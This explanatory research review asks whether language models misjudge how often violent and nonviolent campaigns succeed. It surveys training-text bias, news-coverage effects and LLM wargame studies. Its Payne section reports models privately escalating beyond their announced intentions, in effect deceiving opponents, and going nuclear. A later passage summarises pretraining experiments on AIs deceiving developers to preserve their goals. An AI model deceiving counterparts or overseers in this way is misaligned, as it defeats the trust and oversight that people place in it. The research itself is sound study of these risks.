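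Language models' training data also includes research on civil resistance. The 53% and 26% success rates have appeared in many articles, and official publications repeat the general finding. *Pillars of protest*, published by Norway's aid agency, Norad, lists a nonviolent strategy among the factors that make mass movements more likely to succeed. A model may give accurate-looking averages for the twentieth century by repeating these figures, without being able to judge any individual campaign.

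A language model can still recite the historical success rates, 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, when it forecasts campaigns still in progress. Both rates are now too high, so reciting them would produce overestimates. Testers could detect recitation by checking whether the forecasts cluster around those two figures however promising or hopeless the description of the campaign is.

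### How many campaigns a test would need

The number depends mostly on how unpredictable the outcomes are. For an 80% chance of detecting a relative bias of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of campaigns needed for each method is roughly

n = 7.84 × (V₁ + V₂) / d²

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the forecasting errors for violent and nonviolent campaigns. If the model can do no better than the overall success rate p, each variance is p × (1 − p). With success rates of 26% and 53%, the variances are 0.19 and 0.25, and detecting a ten-point bias takes about 350 campaigns of each kind. With the rates from the 2010s, 8% and 34%, it takes about 235. A model that could tell likely winners from likely losers would have smaller errors, and a variance of 0.10 for each method would reduce the number to about 160.

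Asking a model each question more often doesn't help much in measuring its accuracy. Twenty answers give a better estimate of the model's forecast, but each campaign still has only one outcome to compare it with.

There are far too few unfinished campaigns. Chenoweth's count to 2019 included 63, violent and nonviolent combined. Activists started about ten nonviolent campaigns a year in the 2010s, so collecting 235 new ones at that rate would take more than two decades. A test with 30 campaigns of each kind could reliably detect a bias only if it were at least about 28 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two methods' success rates.

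Testers could get more cases by including smaller protests and campaigns for reform, though these have different success rates and few armed equivalents. They could also test older models. If a model's training data ended in 2023, it doesn't include the outcomes of the campaigns of 2024 to 2026, so testers could treat those cases as unresolved, provided that the model can't search the web. But the results would describe a model few people still use.

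A different kind of test needs far fewer descriptions. The testers would write two versions of each description, changing only the opposition's method from strikes to attacks on police stations, and measure how many points the model adds for nonviolence. If that difference had a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, 50 pairs would be enough to estimate the average to within about four points either way.

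But a hypothetical version of a real campaign, changed only in its methods, has no outcome, so the testers would have to compare the model's answer with estimates of the effect of switching methods. Dworschak's estimates of nonviolence's advantage ranged from 12 to 34 points, depending on the controls. A model that added five points for nonviolence would fall below that range and probably underrate it, while one that added 20 would fall within the range and could be right or wrong.

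## How training text could distort the estimates

Nuclear strategists have written far more about making threats believable than about backing down. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think this helps explain why language models escalate so readily in simulated nuclear crises. The classic texts, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, discuss threats, commitment and resolve. Few authors discuss how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Training text drawn from this literature therefore contains many arguments for escalation and few for restraint.

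Official statements may add to the problem. A deterrent threat works only if the opponent believes it, so governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials and experts discuss the limits of that willingness in private, and those discussions probably never reach the training text.

Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation but admit that reasoning about how models weigh such material is very uncertain. They did not measure how much training text deals with coercion, and the rules of the simulations could also push models to escalate. The literature on threats also covers failure at length, including in Pape's work on sanctions and Sechser's count of military threats. A model trained on many coercive strategies could still give an accurate, low estimate of how often they work.

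### Frequency, success and available options

Training text could make violence seem more common or more successful than it is. It could also supply more ideas for using force than for resisting without it. A model could have one of these errors without the others.

Research on language models has mostly dealt with frequency. People seldom write down what everyone already knows, so unusual things are overrepresented in text. For example, news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes (*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, 2022). In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this imbalance is why models had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, although they easily recognised impossible events.

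Larger models partly overcame this problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), the source of the banana example, found that large models scored almost twice as high as small ones when tested on the typical colours of objects. Today's models are far more capable than any of those. But far fewer people know how many insurgencies fail than know the colour of a banana, so a model has fewer ways to correct a mistake about insurgencies.

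Heavy coverage of violence would not by itself distort the success rate. If newspapers wrote three times as much about every armed campaign, won or lost, readers might overestimate the number of armed campaigns, but 26% of the campaigns they read about would still have succeeded. The success rate changes only if winners get more or less text than losers. Suppose the true success rate is s, and a successful campaign gets k times as much text as a failed one. The share of the text that describes successful campaigns is then

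ks / (ks + 1 − s)

The table applies this to the original NAVCO success rates of 26% and 53%, assuming that successful campaigns get either the same amount of text as failed ones or twice as much. The last column shows the relative bias towards coercion in a model that took its estimates straight from the text.

| Who gets twice as much text | Apparent violent success | Apparent nonviolent success | Relative bias |
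|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 53% | 0 |
| Winners of both kinds | 41% | 69% | −1 point |
| Violent winners only | 41% | 53% | +15 points |
| Nonviolent winners only | 26% | 69% | −16 points |

These figures only illustrate the logic, because a model does not estimate odds by counting words. Text that celebrates every successful revolution would make a model too optimistic about both methods but would hardly bias it towards either. It would bias the model towards coercion only if it favoured armed winners over unarmed ones.

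Training text could also affect which options a model proposes, separately from the odds it gives them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training text probably does not contain arguments for different options in their true proportions. Its example is a governing party that attracts twice as much comment as the opposition because its policies affect everyone. Similarly, a model planning a campaign might propose sabotage before a rent strike, even if it would give the rent strike better odds when asked about both. A test that asks for probabilities would miss this, because the testers supply the options.

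### What newspapers choose to print

In the late 1960s, researchers at Brandeis University hired a clipping service whose staff read every daily newspaper in the United States. They found reports of 1,114 race-related disorders in 1968 and 1969. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, found that the *New York Times* had covered 37.5% of these, including 85% of those in which someone died but only 32% of those with fewer than ten injuries. Disorders far from New York had to be more serious to be covered.

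The *Times* did not always cover severe unrest. In April 1968, it reported the student occupation of buildings at Columbia University, a few miles from its offices, but not a riot in Cincinnati in which two people died and rioters set off more than 50 firebombs.

All these events were disorders, so the study cannot compare coverage of riots with coverage of peaceful marches. Myers and Caniglia cite earlier research which found that violence makes newspapers more likely to cover a protest. Day, Pinckney and Chenoweth (2015), in *Collecting data on nonviolent action*, list a "systematic violence bias in mainstream news reports" among the main obstacles to studying unarmed movements. But newspapers are also more likely to cover larger crowds, and nonviolent campaigns tend to be larger, so editors' preferences do not all work against civil resistance.

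The bias also depends on where the newspaper is. For *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) collected 213,406 articles mentioning Libya from newspapers in 113 countries, published between December 2010 and October 2011, when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Newspapers in non-democratic countries underreported protests and other nonviolent action by his opponents. They also largely ignored the government's atrocities and overreported those of the rebels. Newspapers in democracies did the reverse.

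Baum and Zhukov think that autocrats fear their own citizens will copy a successful revolt abroad, while a free press looks for dramatic changes that will attract readers. If they are right, a model trained mostly on news from democracies might have too much nonviolent protest in its training text. That text might also cover successful revolts more than failed ones, which would make both violent and nonviolent methods look too successful. However, Baum and Zhukov's evidence comes only from Libya, where the uprising became a civil war within weeks.

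### Forecasts for heavily and lightly covered countries

If news coverage influences models' forecasts, those forecasts should differ between countries with heavy coverage and countries with little. Nemkova compared English-language news with records of political violence and protest in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per recorded event, while Israel had 63.9, about 224 times as many.

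Nemkova then asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o whether conflict deaths in a given country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in a given 30-day period. The models saw only the country's name and the dates. Of the 660 cases, 132 were real escalations. The table shows how often each model predicted an escalation, calculated from Nemkova's accuracy figures.

| Countries | Cases | Actually escalated | Llama 3.3 predicted | GPT-4o predicted |
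|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least covered (up to 2 articles per event) | 210 | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| In between | 330 | 22% | 64% | 39% |
| Most covered (over 10 articles per event) | 120 | 4% | 29% | 0% |

Both models predicted escalation far too often overall, which fits the idea that training text makes violence seem more common than it is. But GPT-4o missed all five escalations in the most-covered countries, including Israel's in October 2023, and both models missed all 14 in Colombia and Lebanon. Both models also predicted escalation least often in the most-covered countries, although they should have predicted it most often there if more coverage simply led them to predict more violence.

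One possible explanation is that the training text describes Myanmar and South Sudan almost entirely as places at war, but covers Poland and Israel for many other reasons. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. That conclusion is persuasive for Llama in the least-covered countries, where it gave the same answer 210 times, but less so for GPT-4o in the most-covered ones. Half of the cases in the most-covered group came from Poland and Belarus, where deaths never rose enough to count, so always answering "no" was right for 96% of the group.

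A simple regression using 11 measures of recent violence and no country names did better overall than either model. Its F1 score, which rewards catching real escalations and penalises false alarms, was 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Always predicting escalation would also have scored 0.333. When Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events and protests in each of the previous three months, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. Only the forecasts for the most-covered countries improved.

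The comparison favored the regression, which had learned from earlier months in the same countries and used recent death counts. The models were given no death counts, even in the version with added evidence. Both models are also old. Nemkova had no access to their training text and acknowledges that the study cannot show that coverage caused the errors. The study also does not measure whether the models overestimate how often violence succeeds.

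### Death tolls in four languages

Accounts of the same war differ between languages, so researchers can test whether a model's answers follow its training text. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, how many people had died in each strike. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

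The figures were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take about 11 or 12 points. In Hebrew and Turkish, the model was also much more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. Some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurds instead described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turks in a cave. A smaller check with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern.

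The evidence only partly supports blaming biased newspapers for the model's answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched an archive for news reports from the days after each strike. The death tolls in the Arabic press matched those in an academic database built largely on international news reports, but GPT-3.5's answers in Arabic were much higher than both. The model had apparently used figures from deadlier, better-known strikes, or running totals for a whole war. The search found a death toll in the Turkish press for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may explain why the model so often gave no figure in Turkish. The archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish newspapers.

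A similar substitution could affect forecasts about campaigns. When a model has little information about an uprising in a small country, it may draw on famous ones instead. The direction of the error would depend on which cases it associates with the question. The Cuban revolution would make guerrilla warfare look promising, while the fall of Marcos or the Berlin Wall would favor mass protest. Accurate reporting on each case would not prevent this error, because it comes from applying the wrong case to the question. More capable models probably make it less often, though they too have less information about obscure campaigns than about famous ones.

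### Misjudgements by human authors

Training text also contains human opinions about whether force works, and people may misjudge this in predictable ways. Rothbart and Hallmark (1988) had participants read about two imaginary countries, each building weapons that made war more likely. Each participant took the role of one country's defence minister and rated how well approaches ranging from conciliatory to coercive would change the behaviour of their own country or its rival. Participants thought coercion worked relatively better on the rival than on their own side. The result held in a second experiment, in which participants only imagined being citizens of one of the countries.

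The two groups judged the same pair of countries, so they could not both be right, but the experiments do not show which was wrong. People may overestimate how well threats work on others, or they may underestimate how readily their own side would give in. If they overestimate the effect on others, strategic writing could easily pass the error on, because governments and their advisers write mostly about how to influence rivals.

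Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, find that almost all the predictable errors of judgement that psychologists have recently discovered favour hawkish decisions in a conflict. In the original magazine article, which Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* summarises, they argued that such errors lead national leaders to exaggerate their adversaries' evil intentions. Overconfidence is another such error. Econlib (2015) quotes their account of an experimental wargame in which the researchers found a link between overconfidence and war. Participants first ranked themselves against the other players, then chose in each round whether to negotiate, fight, threaten or surrender.

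The economist Robin Hanson replied to the original article in a letter, reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *Disagreement Case Study*, arguing that inaccurate beliefs do not always lead to bad outcomes. The best salespeople, for example, believe in their product. This objection matters for national leaders, who might benefit from overconfidence, but not for a forecaster, whose only job is to be accurate. Hanson also accepts that the beliefs are wrong.

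A bigger difficulty is that most of these biases affect people before or during a conflict, whereas much of a model's training text was written afterwards. A general may have expected a bombing campaign to succeed within a week, but historians later recorded that it took 78 days. Forecasts, speeches and strategy papers would carry much more of the hawkish bias than histories. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each a model learns from, or which it relies on when it estimates the odds.

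### Reasons to expect the opposite error

Training text could also make models too optimistic about civil resistance. If it leaves out failed strikes and marches more often than failed insurgencies, as the campaign datasets may do, it will overrepresent success among nonviolent campaigns but do so only slightly, or not at all, among violent ones. The last row of the earlier table shows the result.

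The research on civil resistance has also been popularised. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Chronicling Civil Resistance* (2021) says that nonviolent campaigns had more than twice the success rate of armed insurrections, though Chenoweth's own figures put it just under twice. Mathis (2020), writing for the same organisation, calls the doubled success rate "an indubitable truth", but the re-analyses by Dworschak and by Crabtree and Holbein give reason to doubt it. The Ash Center's bleaker figure, that mass movements for democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010, is newer and has had less time to spread.

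Repeating the popular message could also make a model underrate nonviolence. Suppose a model started from the 8% success rate of armed campaigns in the 2010s and doubled it for unarmed ones. It would give unarmed campaigns a 16% chance, well below the success rate of nearly 34% that Chenoweth reports for those years.

Post-training may also favour peaceful answers, since people who rate a model's replies tend to prefer cooperative and socially acceptable ones. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether post-training changes models' predictions of human behaviour. The study used 120 pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. It recorded the probability that each model gave to the possible choices in 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation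 and cooperation.

In games lasting several rounds, the base model predicted people's choices better than the models with post-training in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The models with post-training did better when there was no history to take into account, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The advantage switched even within bargaining games, where the models with post-training won the comparisons for the first round by 61 to 32 and lost those from the second round on by 82 to 4.

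Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave instead of how they actually behave. After a few rounds of a game, real people reward and punish one another for what happened earlier, and models trained to give approved answers predict too little of this. The bias could make a model too hopeful about negotiations between a government and a protest movement. This is consistent with one set of crisis simulations in which a model without post-training escalated the most.

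But the same bias could also make a model overrate coercion. The target of a threat may refuse to comply out of anger, and people who see soldiers shoot protesters may join the protest. A model that expects too little retaliation would miss both reactions and overestimate how often threats and crackdowns work. Shapira and colleagues did not test this, and their small games of bargaining and trade differ greatly from a revolution. Their results show that post-training can distort predictions about conflict, but not whether it would raise or lower the predicted odds for strikes or guerrillas.

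### Experiments that change the training text

None of the evidence so far shows that training text causes a model's errors. Showing this requires training models on different text, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for a different subject, how AI systems are expected to behave. They trained four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, which described AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

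Tice and colleagues then put the models in imaginary situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers to preserve its own goals. The figures show how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training. The researchers had written invented documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not about those in the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
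|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents a model reads can change its choices. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to situations the documents had not described.

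Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model that had read extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a habit more easily once the model has clearly learned it. Text full of coercion might therefore make a model more hawkish before post-training without having the same effect afterward.

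Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly because models will be trained on it. The results from Tice and colleagues give this idea some support, since adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. But Tice and colleagues used language models to write nearly 15 million documents, and nuclear strategists are unlikely to produce that many.

Other researchers have used training text to change models' beliefs as well as their choices. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses invented documents to make models more compassionate towards animals, cites earlier work showing that such documents can strongly affect a model's beliefs, which then affect its behaviour. Training text could therefore plausibly change a model's estimate of how often coercion works, but nobody appears to have tried this.

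An experiment could train copies of a model on histories of invented countries, so that they had no real outcomes to recall. Two copies would be trained on different numbers of armed campaigns with the same share of victories, to test the effect of frequency. Two more would be trained on equal numbers of armed campaigns, half of them victorious in one set and a quarter in the other, to test the effect of success. The researchers would ask each copy for the odds that new violent and nonviolent campaigns would succeed, before and after identical post-training. Another pair could be trained on strategy manuals that described either military or nonviolent methods without mentioning results. The researchers would ask those two copies for a plan and, separately, for the odds, to see whether the manuals had changed only which methods the copies proposed or also their estimates of success.

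Such a test need not take much computing. Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each taking about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, but they got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training. The experiments on compassion for animals started from an existing model with 8 billion parameters and mostly used 2,500 to 5,000 samples of text.

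## What language models choose in simulated crises

Researchers began putting language models in charge of imaginary countries after the US military started testing such models for planning in 2023. These simulations mostly record the models' actions, so they give only indirect evidence of the models' forecasts. A threat against a rival may reflect a forecast that the threat will work, or it may only reproduce how leaders behave in the model's training text.

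### Wargames in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model wrote up the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

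All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. The countries tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training on human ratings, escalated most. It also received less of the game's history than the others, though the researchers found this made little difference.

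In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario, and took little account of what kind of opponent they faced. The models in both studies are long out of date.

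### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's study, published in February 2026, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries in the games loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

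On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options on an "escalation ladder" adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each option a value but showed the models only the descriptions.

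| Type of option | Number | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, partial withdrawal, proposing a ceasefire |
| Return to start line | 1 | 0 | Moving all forces back to their positions before the crisis |
| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear alert, test explosion, one tactical strike |
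| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, threatening to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attacking the capital and other cities |

The announcements were often misleading. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on 72% and 75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. Claude did as it had announced 84% of the time when it chose an action below 200, but when it chose one between 200 and 500, it went further than announced 70% of the time. A researcher who studied only the public statements would have badly underestimated how far Claude would go.

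### How often the models went nuclear

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model has 14 results, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
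| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached the level for tactical use, also in 95%. Each figure is 20 games out of 21. In the game that never reached tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. The table's rates for tactical use are lower because they count each side separately.

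The 95% figure for tactical use may also slightly overstate how common nuclear strikes were. It covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Their mildest choice was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. That option moves every soldier back to where the crisis began, which is surely a kind of withdrawal, although Payne concludes that the models never chose to withdraw. He suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring also gave them a good reason not to concede, because the side that chose the more escalatory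 action generally gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game.

### Games with a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table shows that the deadline changed who won in games between different models.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
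|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. Its median highest action rose from 175 (the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons) in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games. It reached the level for tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended results and in all eight deadline games. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

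In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

A model can make this choice even if it estimates that force will probably fail. Suppose it estimates no chance of winning through restraint and a 10% chance of winning with a nuclear strike. If its only goal is to win, it should choose the strike. GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline is therefore weak evidence that it overestimates how often force works.

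The deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the briefing told both models that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, it warned that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

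### How accidents caused two of the three strategic wars

Models' actions reached 1000, the level of strategic nuclear war, three times. Only Gemini chose that level deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent attack.

GPT-5.2 reached strategic war (1000) twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be low, medium or high. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and an accident raised it one step to 1000. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes (725), and an accident raised them three steps to 1000.

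GPT-5.2 had described those tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not. The 14% in the table above therefore measures how often GPT-5.2's actions ended in strategic war, even though it never chose that option.

Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident was notified, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions invited models to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

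### Whether threats made opponents back down

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those at the level for tactical use, though a table in his appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14%, for tactical use. He also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, so the 27% is weak evidence about threats from the other two models.

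These rates are hard to compare with the record of real threats, which in Sechser's data won full compliance 41% of the time. Payne's games counted a move from a nuclear strike to a nuclear threat as de-escalation, though an opponent who did this had hardly given in. Payne also does not report how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions, so we can't tell whether nuclear actions encouraged de-escalation or made opponents more aggressive.

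The count also leaves out actions on the last turn of a game, because the opponent had no chance to respond. These include the strikes that won games outright, such as GPT-5.2's in the contest over minerals.

Escalation often won, even though threats seldom made opponents back down. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by repeatedly escalating further than they did. Models would have been right to predict that escalation would gain territory, because the rules guaranteed it in most cases, but usually wrong to predict that a rival would back down after a nuclear threat. The models' actions alone do not show which of these outcomes they predicted.

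### What the forecasts reveal about beliefs

Payne's study is unusual in recording the models' forecasts of their rivals' moves before they acted. The table shows how far these forecasts were from the rival's actual move, in points on the escalation ladder. A positive number in the third column means the rival was more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average size of error | Actual move minus forecast, on average | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
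|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its rivals showed. It could have overestimated the effect of its own threats, but it could equally have assumed that its rivals were as cautious as it was. Payne's explanation is closer to the second. He cites a game in which GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude went further than it had announced and attributed this to poor self-control, though Claude seems to have done it deliberately.

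The average error also depends heavily on a few dramatic turns, because the values on the ladder are unevenly spaced. If a model predicts a conventional assault (80) and its rival threatens to destroy cities (850), the forecast is wrong by 770 points, which adds about as much to the total as 18 turns with errors of 43 points each.

Claude's results make it harder to blame escalation on bad forecasts. On average, Claude neither overestimated nor underestimated its rivals by much, yet it reached the levels for tactical use and strategic threats more often than either of the other two models. Gemini predicted more aggression than it met, and this overestimate may explain some of its own aggression. With only three models, any pattern could be a coincidence, but Claude's results show that a model can escalate a great deal while predicting its rival's actions fairly accurately.

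None of these forecasts is an estimate of whether coercion works. Each model predicted what its rival would do next, but not how the rival's behaviour would change if the model made a threat. To measure that belief, a researcher would need two forecasts on the same turn:

believed effect of a threat = rival's expected move without the threat − rival's expected move with it

If a model predicted that its rival would choose 175 without a threat and 80 with one, its forecasts would imply that the threat lowers the rival's choice by 95 points. The researcher would then compare this with the threat's actual effect in the game. The accident rule offers a rough way to measure that effect, because it made some actions more aggressive more or less at random. Payne could compare rivals' behavior after accidents with their behavior after similar actions that went as planned. The estimate would be imprecise,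 because only 46 turns involved accidents.

The models' written reasoning, about 780,000 words, contains some more direct evidence. In one game, Claude wrote that a strategic threat "may shock them into recognizing the catastrophic trajectory we're on". In another, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude might be overestimating how much nuclear signals would constrain an opponent. Payne counted how often the models referred to credibility and commitment, but not how often they predicted that a threat would succeed. He has published the full results, so another researcher could count those predictions and check them against the rival's next move.

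### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger study from late 2026 found far less use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Half were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, or limiting them by agreement. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences to the scenarios, then put each prompt to every model five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

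In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model that picked at random from the five options would have chosen a nuclear one 40% of the time. Nearly all the nuclear answers recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

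The low rate of nuclear use does not contradict Payne's 95% as sharply as it seems to. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, and an average game involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Repeated choices could therefore explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. Payne's models also had to respond to an opponent who often escalated too, and his scoring rewarded them for going further. Jensen and colleagues did not score the answers or tell the models what happened next.

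The models gave the same answer on all five attempts at an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Some of Payne's 21 games might well have ended differently if he had run them again.

The models' choices varied considerably with the country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. The difference may reflect bias in the models, or it may reflect what they had learned about each country's policy. The researchers read 136 answers from across the eight models, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival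 and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

A model that was forceful in one kind of scenario was not always forceful in another. Claude was among the least likely to recommend nuclear options in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by one of the two organisations behind the study, cautions against treating the results as a verdict on any model.

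The limited menus also affected the results. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options and propose their own. The models did this in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms-control proposals were for conditional cooperation, which the original menu did not allow. A model that refused to cooperate in the main study might therefore sometimes have agreed to cooperate on certain conditions.

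The study has no correct or human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it cannot show that 8% or 23% is too high. The researchers also did not ask whether a nuclear threat would succeed. A model's recommendation to make one might reflect a prediction that the rival would back down, or an assumption that the country's leaders would want to look strong at home.

The same two organisations, Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had earlier produced the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark (2025), which measured how often models recommended escalation in a wider range of foreign-policy crises. The models differed widely, and their advice again depended on which country they were advising. Like the nuclear benchmark, it did not measure how likely the recommendations were to work.

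### The Greenland simulation

In the studies by Rivera, Payne and Jensen, the models mostly played powerful or nuclear-armed states. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) also had models play weaker parties, in a simulation of President Trump's pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Eight models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game included all six roles and lasted five rounds.

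Each player had eight possible actions. Adl and Williams counted four of them as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and withdrawing from an alliance. In the English-language games, the models chose one of these 10.7% of the time when given a plain description of the dispute. The rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. The coercion prompt also raised a broader measure of escalation for all eight models. The increase was tiny for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6, with the other models in between.

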